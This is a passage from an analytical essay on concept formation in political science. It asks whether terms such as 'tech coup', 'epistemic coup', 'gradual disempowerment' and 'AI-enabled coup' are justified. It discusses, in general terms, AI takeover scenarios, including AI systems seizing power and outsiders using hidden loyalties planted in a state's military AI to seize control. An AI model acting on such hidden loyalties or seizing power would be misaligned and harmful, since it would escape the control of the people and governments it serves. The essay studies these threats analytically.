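*The Great Outsourcing of Government*, a review of Schaake's book in Stanford Social Innovation Review, summarises her warning as saying that governments have *ceded* too much power to Silicon Valley. The word "coup" adds the claim that power was taken against the victim's will, whereas a government that outsources a task has agreed to do so and can usually end the contract. Schaake seems to need both ideas, because she asks elected leaders to resist corporate lobbying and regulate the companies, which they can do only if they still hold power.

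The examples in the book's summary fit "seizing power from governments" poorly. Facial recognition firms help the police track citizens, and spyware companies sell to anyone who can pay, including autocrats, so both make some governments more powerful. Cryptocurrency cost millions of people their savings and threatens financial stability, which are serious harms but not seizures of power. "Lobbying" is a better word for how companies resist regulation, and "state capture" would apply where they write the rules themselves.

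Others have since applied the label still more widely. The journalist Maria Ressa wrote in an endorsement that Schaake "rightfully" calls it the "tech coup", and listed chips, satellites, addictive design and surveillance for profit. Kolbe-Guyot, in *Book Review*, recommended the book partly because Musk had joined the new US administration and other technology leaders had stood beside the president at his inauguration. In Schaake's account, companies take power *from* governments. If their leaders now share power with a government, the label is being applied to a different case, closer to Salvaggio's. Adeusi's title, *Unelected Digital Sovereigns?*, uses the noun "sovereigns" instead, which criticises the power companies hold without making a claim about how they got it.

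### What the law doesn't cover

Zuboff gives the best argument for using a strong word, that existing legal categories miss what has happened. In 2020 American authorities sued Google and Facebook for abusing their market power. Zuboff supported the lawsuits but thought they addressed the wrong harm. She compares the situation to that of Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke into 34 companies in 1911. Together these were worth more than the original, and the largest grew into new oil empires. Even a perfect remedy for the monopoly would have done nothing about climate change, because the smaller companies would still have sold oil. Similarly, breaking up Facebook would leave several companies collecting personal data.

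Zuboff thinks privacy law has a similar gap. People have always assumed that they can decide who knows about their experiences, but no law states this right because nobody had systematically threatened it before. She compares it to the right to sit down or yawn. She argues that new rights come from new conditions, as when the spread of photography led Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, to argue for a right to privacy.

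This is a good reason to want new laws, and it also means the epistemic coup doesn't meet the criterion of illegality, because the companies couldn't break a law that didn't exist. But it doesn't show that "coup" is the right word. Zuboff had already coined "surveillance capitalism" for the business of collecting data on people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it. That term describes the practice and points towards her remedy, which is to ban the large-scale collection of such data and remove the profit from it.

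The word "coup" adds the claims that someone meant to take power and that the public should treat the result as illegitimate. Zuboff argues at length that the result is illegitimate, but her evidence of intent is weaker. She describes companies that wanted profits and spent heavily on lobbying to protect them. In her account, Mark Zuckerberg only had to let Facebook's algorithms run at the most damaging moments. Private companies would override democratic government only in the fourth stage, so "coup" describes the outcome she fears better than the previous twenty years.

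Zuboff might reply that she was using a metaphor. People who say "computer virus" aren't stretching the biologist's concept, because everyone knows the program isn't alive. Zuboff partly admits that she has changed the meaning of "coup", since she distinguishes the epistemic coup from Trump's attempted "political coup". But she also calls it "the other coup", as if the two were of the same kind.

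One way to tell whether a metaphor has become a claim is to look at what the writer infers from it. Zuboff asks for new rights and limits on data collection, and her case for them would be the same without the word "coup". Salvaggio's argument depends more on the literal meaning, because he claims that officials are taking Congress's powers. His label meets more of the criteria than Zuboff's or Schaake's, so readers are more likely to take it literally, which increases the risk of stretching.

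A loose metaphor also makes it easy to coin variants. The print edition of the *New York Times* ran Zuboff's essay under the headline "The Knowledge Coup", and on the same day a scholar's blog, e²mc, discussed it in a post titled *The information coup*. Her "epistemic coup" thus had three names on the day it appeared in print, the kind of duplication that worried Collier and Levitsky.

### A new term with no perpetrator

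The term "gradual disempowerment" doesn't stretch the concept of a coup, because it doesn't use the word. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a plotter. They start from the idea that societies serve people partly because they need them. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Companies depend on workers, whose share of American national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and on customers with money to spend.

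If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. They also argue that fixing one part of society can weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

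*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year later by one of the paper's authors, reports that the *Economist* and the *Guardian* had run articles on the idea, and that it tends to appeal to people outside AI safety more than the idea of AI turning against humanity does. The author is not a neutral judge, but this is some evidence that a writer can draw attention to a slow shift of power without calling it a coup.

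Its meaning is less settled. The same author admits that people are still confused about the term, partly because the paper both introduced the concept and argued that it would happen. The post lists ten interpretations, including companies and governments that don't care about people, capitalism, evolution, and people losing skills because they rely on AI. Under one, advertising and money in politics are already disempowering people. The author also considers gradual disempowerment entirely compatible with AI systems seizing power. A concept that can include both advertising and an AI takeover comes close to failing Sartori's test for very general concepts, because it is hard to say what it excludes.

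"Gradual" is also unclear. Kulveit and colleagues use it mainly to mean that AI improves without a sudden jump in ability, but the consequences could still be abrupt. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. The paper gives no timescale for the whole process.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. By the paper's own definition, rich people who can still command resources don't seem to be disempowered, at least not fully. "Relative disempowerment" therefore looks like a diminished subtype, as "illiberal democracy" does.

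It is hard to tell whether any of this is happening without knowing what counts as power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats the meaning of "human disempowerment" as a question to settle before judging how likely an AI takeover is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular content that people create. But according to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, many such measures don't separate uses of AI that weaken people from uses that help them. A programmer who lets AI write all the code may have lost control of the work or may simply be getting more done. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among the questions that still need research.

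### Who would lose power, and who would resist?

*Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment* argues for using the phrase less, because writers often mean any scenario in which humans slowly lose power, while readers think of the specific argument in the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. It suggests "disempowerment which is gradual" for the broader sense. Commenters replied that most people will take the words literally anyway, and that no wording would remove every doubt, since "gradual" may mean ten years to one reader and five to another. The author answered that the misunderstanding could be unusually large here, and that people might think there is more agreement about the idea than there is.

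This may already have happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) codes "gradual loss of control" as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event, which agrees with Kulveit and colleagues. But the paper illustrates this risk with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, and its description of the risk includes a critical event that triggers a catastrophe, which Kulveit and colleagues don't require.

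A more fundamental criticism is that some humans would keep their power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argues that if AI did all the work, its earnings would go to the people who owned it, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. A few dozen heads of governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to agree on a response. The critic thinks power is much more likely to become concentrated in this group, and guesses that well-behaved AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals. The critic considers "gradual disempowerment" a useful way of looking at these two dangers, but not a separate danger.

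Kulveit and colleagues have partial answers. They argue that ownership may not be enough to keep power when an economy changes quickly, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. They also argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because the users would be competing with one another. For example, an AI system told to raise a company's profits might do so by replacing its staff.

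These answers don't show how a handful of very powerful people would fail to cooperate to save themselves. But the critic tried to build the best version of the scenario, with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, and found it more convincing than expected.

If the critic is right, "disempowerment of humanity" misdescribes the outcome, because some people would gain. It still wouldn't be a coup, because in the critic's version members of the elite could let competition run its course without doing anything illegal or even seeking power. "Concentration of power" would be a more accurate name, and it would prompt readers to ask who benefits.

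Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if technology alone determined the outcome. History suggests that people would interpret the change, organise and fight over it. Jedlička's own term, "social singularity", means a sudden social upheaval set off by people's expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not that AI arrives. It names a period of conflict, so the criteria for a coup don't apply to it either.

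The complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes on AI and stronger democratic institutions, and argue that competition would weaken these measures. But a term that names no perpetrator does make resistance harder to picture, because people need to know whom to oppose. Kulveit and colleagues do identify someone in places, pointing out that AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation to protect their profits. Calling that part of the process "lobbying" lets opponents know which companies to watch and which laws to defend.

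## When does a new category earn its place?

"Lobbying" is a more exact name for what AI companies do to protect their profits than a new word would be. Sometimes, though, no existing word fits, and a new one is needed. Political scientists have published several standards for telling these situations apart. The standards weren't written with AI in mind, but they suggest some practical tests for labels such as "AI-enabled coup".

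### What makes a concept good?

To the intension and extension of a concept, Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, adds a third part, the word itself. In a good concept the three match, and he lists eight qualities that help:

- familiarity: the word and its definition fit what people already mean
- resonance: the word is memorable
- parsimony: the word and its list of attributes are short
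- coherence: the attributes belong together
- differentiation: people can tell the concept from its neighbours
- depth: the cases have much in common besides the attributes that define them
- theoretical utility: the concept helps people to build theories
- field utility: the words around it stay as useful as before

A concept can have some of these qualities and lack others. Gerring's example of an incoherent concept is the "curly head of state". Anyone could decide whether a president has curly hair, but nothing connects the hair with the office. He explains depth by comparing the American South with the American West. Most historians could list many more features shared by the southern states than by the western ones, so people learn more about a state when they hear that it is in the South.

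Gerring sees concept formation as a series of trade-offs, because improving one quality of a concept often damages another, and he doubts that fixed rules can settle them. "Ideology", for instance, has at least 35 possible attributes. A scholar who drops most of them makes it easier to tell an ideology from a worldview, but departs from what many readers take the word to mean. Gerring therefore compares a concept with the available alternatives. He praises Barbara Geddes, who defined "administrative reform" mostly as hiring civil servants on merit. She admitted that this might not be the most important part of reform, but reform packages nearly always included it and she could check whether it had happened. A critic of her definition would have to offer one that did better overall.

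Gerring is stricter about new words because they depart furthest from familiar usage. He expects anyone who coins one to show that no existing word will do.

He doesn't fault a concept for covering few cases. "Nuclear war" covers one at most, and widening the concept would ruin it. So the lack of any cases of an "AI-enabled coup" is not by itself an objection to the term. He also doesn't insist on neutral words, since nobody could define slavery or genocide without mentioning things that people condemn. The alarming connotation of "coup" is therefore not a fault if the event really is a coup.

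Sartori had taken a different approach in 1984, when he published a set of rules for analysing concepts. Gerring quotes the opening ones, which require researchers to check whether a word has more than one meaning, whether it is clear which cases the word covers, and whether an author keeps to the declared meaning throughout. Sartori also thought language was clearest when each thing had one name and each name referred to one thing. According to Collier and Gerring (2009), in *Concepts and Method in Social Science*, he held that new terms and meanings shouldn't create overlap or confusion in the "semantic field", the group of related words around a concept.

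Gerring finds these rules hard to dispute but not much help, because Sartori keeps adding "all other things being equal", and they aren't equal when improving one quality of a concept worsens another. Collier and Gerring think standards are worth having even if scholars can't always meet them. The two approaches nearly agree on new words, since Gerring's "field utility" is close to Sartori's rule about neighbouring words. Either man could ask someone who coins "AI coup" what that leaves for "self-coup" and "state capture" to describe.

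Collier and Adcock would also ask what the concept is for, since they don't think general arguments about what democracy inherently is can settle the matter. They say such arguments are tempting because people tend to believe that each thing has one correct name. A good name makes an argument easier to follow and remember, but one that merely feels right can turn into a slogan, and people may then treat a loose set of attributes as a single object.

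### Vivid words and open concepts

In his introduction to the 2026 collection he edited with Elkins, Collier describes his attraction to vivid terms. At his doctoral defence in 1970, an examiner pressed him to explain how the squatter settlements he had studied in Lima differed from slums. Unsatisfied with his answer, the examiner asked, "Mr. Collier, can't you be analytic?" Afterwards Collier paid close attention to how other scholars named things. He admires "exit, voice, and loyalty", Albert Hirschman's names for the ways people respond when an organisation declines, and "vertical archipelago", John Murra's name for Andean communities clustered at different elevations. He found "squatter settlement" and "slum" less lively but appropriate, and kept using them.

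Collier acknowledges that terms can multiply too much, but he thinks innovation usually strengthens a concept. His main example is "corporatism", which Philippe Schmitter first described as a way of representing interests and later, after criticism, as a way of mediating between them. Scholars also divided it into subtypes. Both changes refined a word already in use, which is easier to defend than coining a new one.

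Meade and Walton (2025), in *Theory Reconstruction*, object to the usual advice to leave established concepts alone. One of their examples is James Scott's study of class relations in a Malaysian rice-farming village, which he began in 1978. Scott would have been happy to find a revolution in the making, but he later said that "basically nothing was happening" there. The peasants were, however, quietly dragging their feet and evading demands. Leading theories of the time, which assumed that the ideas of the ruling class dominated such people, couldn't account for this. Scott therefore revised the concept of class relations to include everyday resistance. If he had followed the usual advice, he might have dismissed the village as an exception.

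Meade and Walton use Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblances to treat a concept as a collection of related things whose meaning depends on context. They describe four ways to rework a concept: revise its features, extend it to a new context, divide it into subcategories, or break up a familiar contrast between two concepts. They worry that fixed definitions carry the assumptions of the scholars who wrote them. For example, political scientists who think sovereignty belongs to states overlook Indigenous nations that understand it as a people's inherent power to govern itself.

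This case is strongest where somebody has observed something that the old concept can't accommodate. Backsliding offers many chances for that, since a civil servant who loses access to a payments system may notice power changing hands long before a scholar could date an illegal act. But nobody has observed the seizure of a state with AI, so no observation yet conflicts with the established meaning of "coup". Most of the scholars Meade and Walton praise also adapted a concept to a particular puzzle without trying to change its core definition, and Scott said openly what he was revising, so neither approach is stretching by Sartori's standard.

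### Five tests

The following tests draw on these standards and on the disputes over democracies and coups, but none of the writers proposed them in this form.

1. Does an existing term already cover the cases?
2. Can two coders, meaning people who sort cases by a written definition, apply the boundary and agree?
3. Do the cases differ from their neighbours in cause or consequence?
4. Do they call for a different remedy?
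5. Is the noun still true without the adjective?

The existing-term test combines Sartori's objection to synonyms with Gerring's demand that anyone who coins a word show that existing words are inadequate. A researcher should also consider broader words. Gerring notes that someone who studies Britain, France and Germany and then adds Hungary and Poland can use "Europe" instead of redefining "Western Europe".

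The coder test applies Gerring's criterion of differentiation. Mair quotes Sartori's view that we have a concept of something when we can distinguish it from what it is not. Two people can check this by sorting the same events separately and comparing their answers, but the share of answers that match can mislead. Suppose each coder accepts 18 of 20 events and rejects two. If they reject different events, they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 percent, without agreeing on a single rejection. Two people who each accepted 90 percent of events at random would agree slightly more often, 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

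The test of causes and consequences draws on Gerring's criteria of depth and theoretical utility. He quotes the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, who called a classification artificial if we can't do more with it than we first intended. The difference in causes or consequences therefore has to lie outside the definition. Collier's dissertation is a good model. He defined squatter settlements by how people had obtained their land and housing, and left out self-help among neighbours because he wanted to study it as an outcome. If he had included self-help in the definition, he would have found it in every squatter settlement and learned nothing from finding it.

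Gerring was writing for social scientists, and none of his eight qualities concerns what people should do about the thing they are naming. Howie and Bagnall (2020) also propose eight criteria, one of which is "practical utility". The remedy test is a narrow version of that criterion, prompted by Marsteintredet and Malamud's worry that giving two things the same name leads people to expect the same remedy for both. The noun test separates classical subtypes, such as "military coup", from diminished ones, such as "illiberal democracy".

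The tests are not equally important, so a label should not be judged by how many it passes. A category is worth having only if its cases differ from others in cause, consequence or remedy and existing terms do not cover them. A "Tuesday coup", defined as a coup that happens on a Tuesday, fails because only the day distinguishes it from other coups, even though coders would agree almost perfectly on which coups qualify, the noun is accurate and no existing word covers them. If a category is worth having, the coder test then shows whether people can use it. The noun test affects only the name, because a useful category with a misleading noun just needs a better noun.

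### A state seized by a small group from outside

A few people who hold no public office could illegally seize control of a state using weapons that AI systems operate. Existing terms cover much of this, since a group that builds its own drones resembles a rebel or mercenary force. But they don't cover outsiders who turn the state's own automated weapons against its government, as a supplier of military AI might. Gerring calls something like this a "homeless entity", because it could make a good concept but has no name.

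Coders would have trouble deciding what counts as "small", whether a contractor is "outside the state", and how much use of AI is enough. A usable definition would replace these terms with things a coder can check, such as whether any plotter held a state post on the day of the seizure and whether AI systems operated the weapons that overcame the government. Researchers could test the definition before any real seizure by giving two coders the same invented scenarios and seeing where they disagree. But good agreement wouldn't prove much, because the writer of a scenario supplies every fact, and real plotters would hide who controlled the weapons.

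There are reasons to expect a takeover with automated weapons to differ from a rebellion in its causes and consequences. Rebels need recruits, whom a government can notice, infiltrate or win over, and their leaders have to keep those recruits loyal after victory. A small group with automated weapons might escape both constraints, and so strike with less warning and rule for longer. Neither prediction is part of the definition, so either could turn out to be false.

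The remedies differ too, though less than they first seem to. Vetting an army's officers won't reveal a loyalty hidden in its software, so someone has to test the software. But Davidson and colleagues' advice that armies use AI from several independent developers adapts the old precaution of splitting an army into rival forces.

"Coup" is the wrong noun under Powell and Thyne's definition, because outsiders can't lead one. "Seizure of power" stays accurate whatever adjective comes before it, and people may also dispute it less. Collier reports that John Gerring and Lee Cojocaru studied hundreds of concepts and found that people are more likely to dispute one that is widely used, abstract, or strongly positive or negative. "Coup" is at least widely used and strongly negative.

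The broad category is therefore not justified, but there is a provisional case for a narrower one that covers outsiders who seize a state using the state's own automated forces.

### Backsliding speeded up by AI

If an elected government uses AI to weaken the courts or purge the civil service faster than it otherwise could, "backsliding" already describes what it is doing. A longer label such as "AI-enabled backsliding" would also be accurate, but it would add only the method and speed.

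Coders could agree on whether a government used AI and, with scores such as V-Dem's, on how quickly its institutions declined. They would struggle to agree on whether AI sped up the decline, because they would have to judge how fast it would have happened without AI. Researchers can study that question better if they leave AI out of the definition and compare backsliding governments that rely heavily on AI with those that don't. A category limited to cases where someone has already decided that AI made the difference would give them no comparison group. Even a good comparison could mislead, since the governments in the greatest hurry may also be more likely to turn to AI.

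Speed is a difference of degree, but it can change the outcome. Suppose a government needs three years to replace the senior civil service with loyalists, and the courts take 18 months to rule that the dismissals are illegal. The ruling comes when about half the officials are still in place. If AI lets the government do without those officials within six months, the same ruling comes a year too late.

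If governments regularly finished seizing power before courts or voters could respond, scholars would have good reason to separate fast cases from slow ones. They should then name the category after speed, because a government with emergency powers might be just as quick without AI.

Most of the remedies are familiar, such as independent courts and fair elections. Davidson and colleagues' rule that government AI shouldn't serve partisan interests would be new, and faster court procedures might help. Legislators can write the rule and the procedures without naming a new kind of backsliding.

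| Test | Small outside group using AI | What would change the verdict | Backsliding speeded up by AI | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an existing term cover it? | Partly | Scholars openly extend "coup" to outsiders who take over state forces | Yes | Cases with no elected government behind them |
| Can two coders agree? | Not yet | Checkable rules about office and weapons | No | A reliable estimate of the speed without AI |
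| Different cause or consequence? | Probably, but there are no cases | Groups that still depend on many helpers | Not shown | Governments that regularly finish before courts or voters can respond |
| Different remedy? | Partly | Ordinary checks on officers also catch hidden loyalties | Mostly not | A safeguard that works only when the government uses AI |
| Is the noun true by itself? | Not "coup", but "seizure of power" is | A wider rule about who can carry out a coup | Yes | A country that was no longer democratic when the process began |

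### Checking the tests on the self-coup

Scholars have had decades to find out whether "self-coup" is a useful term. When people adopted it, there was a real gap to fill, because scholars had long since stopped using "coup" in Naudé's sense. Powell and Thyne rejected 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders, which gives some idea of the size of the gap.

"Self-coup" soon became one of several terms for the same thing, along with *autogolpe*, "auto-coup", "executive coup" and "incumbent takeover". Sartori wanted to prevent this sort of duplication. *Autogolpe* is much more common on Google Scholar, so a student who searches only for "self-coup" will probably miss much of the research.

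The Cline Center counts self-coups as coup events, Monty and Donna Marshall track them separately, and Powell and Thyne leave them out. Powell and Thyne's figure of 52 self-coups includes only those that someone had already listed as coups, so comparing it with the 457 coup attempts they count would probably make self-coups look rarer than they were.

The boundary of the "auto-coup" category is also uncertain. Maxwell Cameron's definition requires a president to close the legislature and the courts, so it would include Fujimori in 1992 but not Trump in 2021. The Cline Center and the Marshalls, however, use "auto-coup" for Trump's conduct. De Bruin was still asking in 2022 what counts as an attack on a legislature.

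The category does much better on consequences. Svolik could see that established democracies resist coups much better than incumbent takeovers only because he separated the two. The remedies differ as well. Dividing the army into rival forces may protect a president from a coup, but it doesn't protect the legislature from a president whom all those forces obey. However, the noun "coup" doesn't apply under Powell and Thyne's definition, which is why Marsteintredet and Malamud had such difficulty fitting the self-coup into their scheme.

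Applied in 1992, the tests would have supported a new category but raised doubts about its boundary and its noun, both of which scholars have since disputed. This is only modest support for the tests, because they draw on those same disputes. The self-coup is also an easy case because the term survived. A fairer trial would use a list of terms that scholars coined in the 1990s, with coders who didn't know which had lasted. Even then, some terms might have lasted because their names were vivid.

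### What each mistake costs

An unnecessary label splits up evidence that belongs together. Gerring warns that scholars who redefine one term can take cases away from related terms. Suppose there are ten military coups in a decade, and in four of them the officers rely on AI to command their forces. If some researchers classify those four as "AI-enabled coups" and others leave them off a list of military coups, anyone who reads only that list will count six and may conclude that soldiers have become less dangerous. Both groups will also have fewer cases to learn from.

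Researchers can avoid this by adding a column to an existing dataset that records what AI did in each event. They can separate the cases later if AI turns out to matter. But a column helps only with events already in the dataset. A company head who took over the army's robots would be missing from a dataset that only counts perpetrators from within the state, just as self-coups are missing from Powell and Thyne's.

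A missing label is a problem because people seldom collect evidence about something they have no word for. Scholars who studied peasants only when outsiders organised them into revolution overlooked the everyday resistance that Scott saw. Rules can have similar gaps. A software supplier who seized a state using that state's own weapons might not clearly fall under any heading in the Lomé Declaration.

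People can drop a needless word later, though that takes time. If Davidson and colleagues are right that a seizure of power with AI could be irreversible, it might be too late afterward to add a missing one. This is a good reason to name such a threat on weaker evidence than a historian would want. But the same reasoning would justify a label for any imaginable disaster, so it needs support from a specific account of how the threat would work. It also doesn't justify the word "coup", and if Weyland is right about repeated alarms, using a stronger word than necessary does harm too.

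A plain description can replace a name for a while. Gerring observes that "political belief-system" is fine once in a paragraph but awkward three times, which is one reason people keep saying "ideology". He also quotes the philosopher Richard Robinson, who thought that short expressions help people understand a subject because they can hold more of it in mind at once. Engineers who test military software can manage with "a loyalty that the supplier has hidden in the system", but a parliament debating a law against it will probably want something shorter. Whoever supplies the name should explain why they chose it and what its drawbacks are, as Geddes did with "administrative reform".
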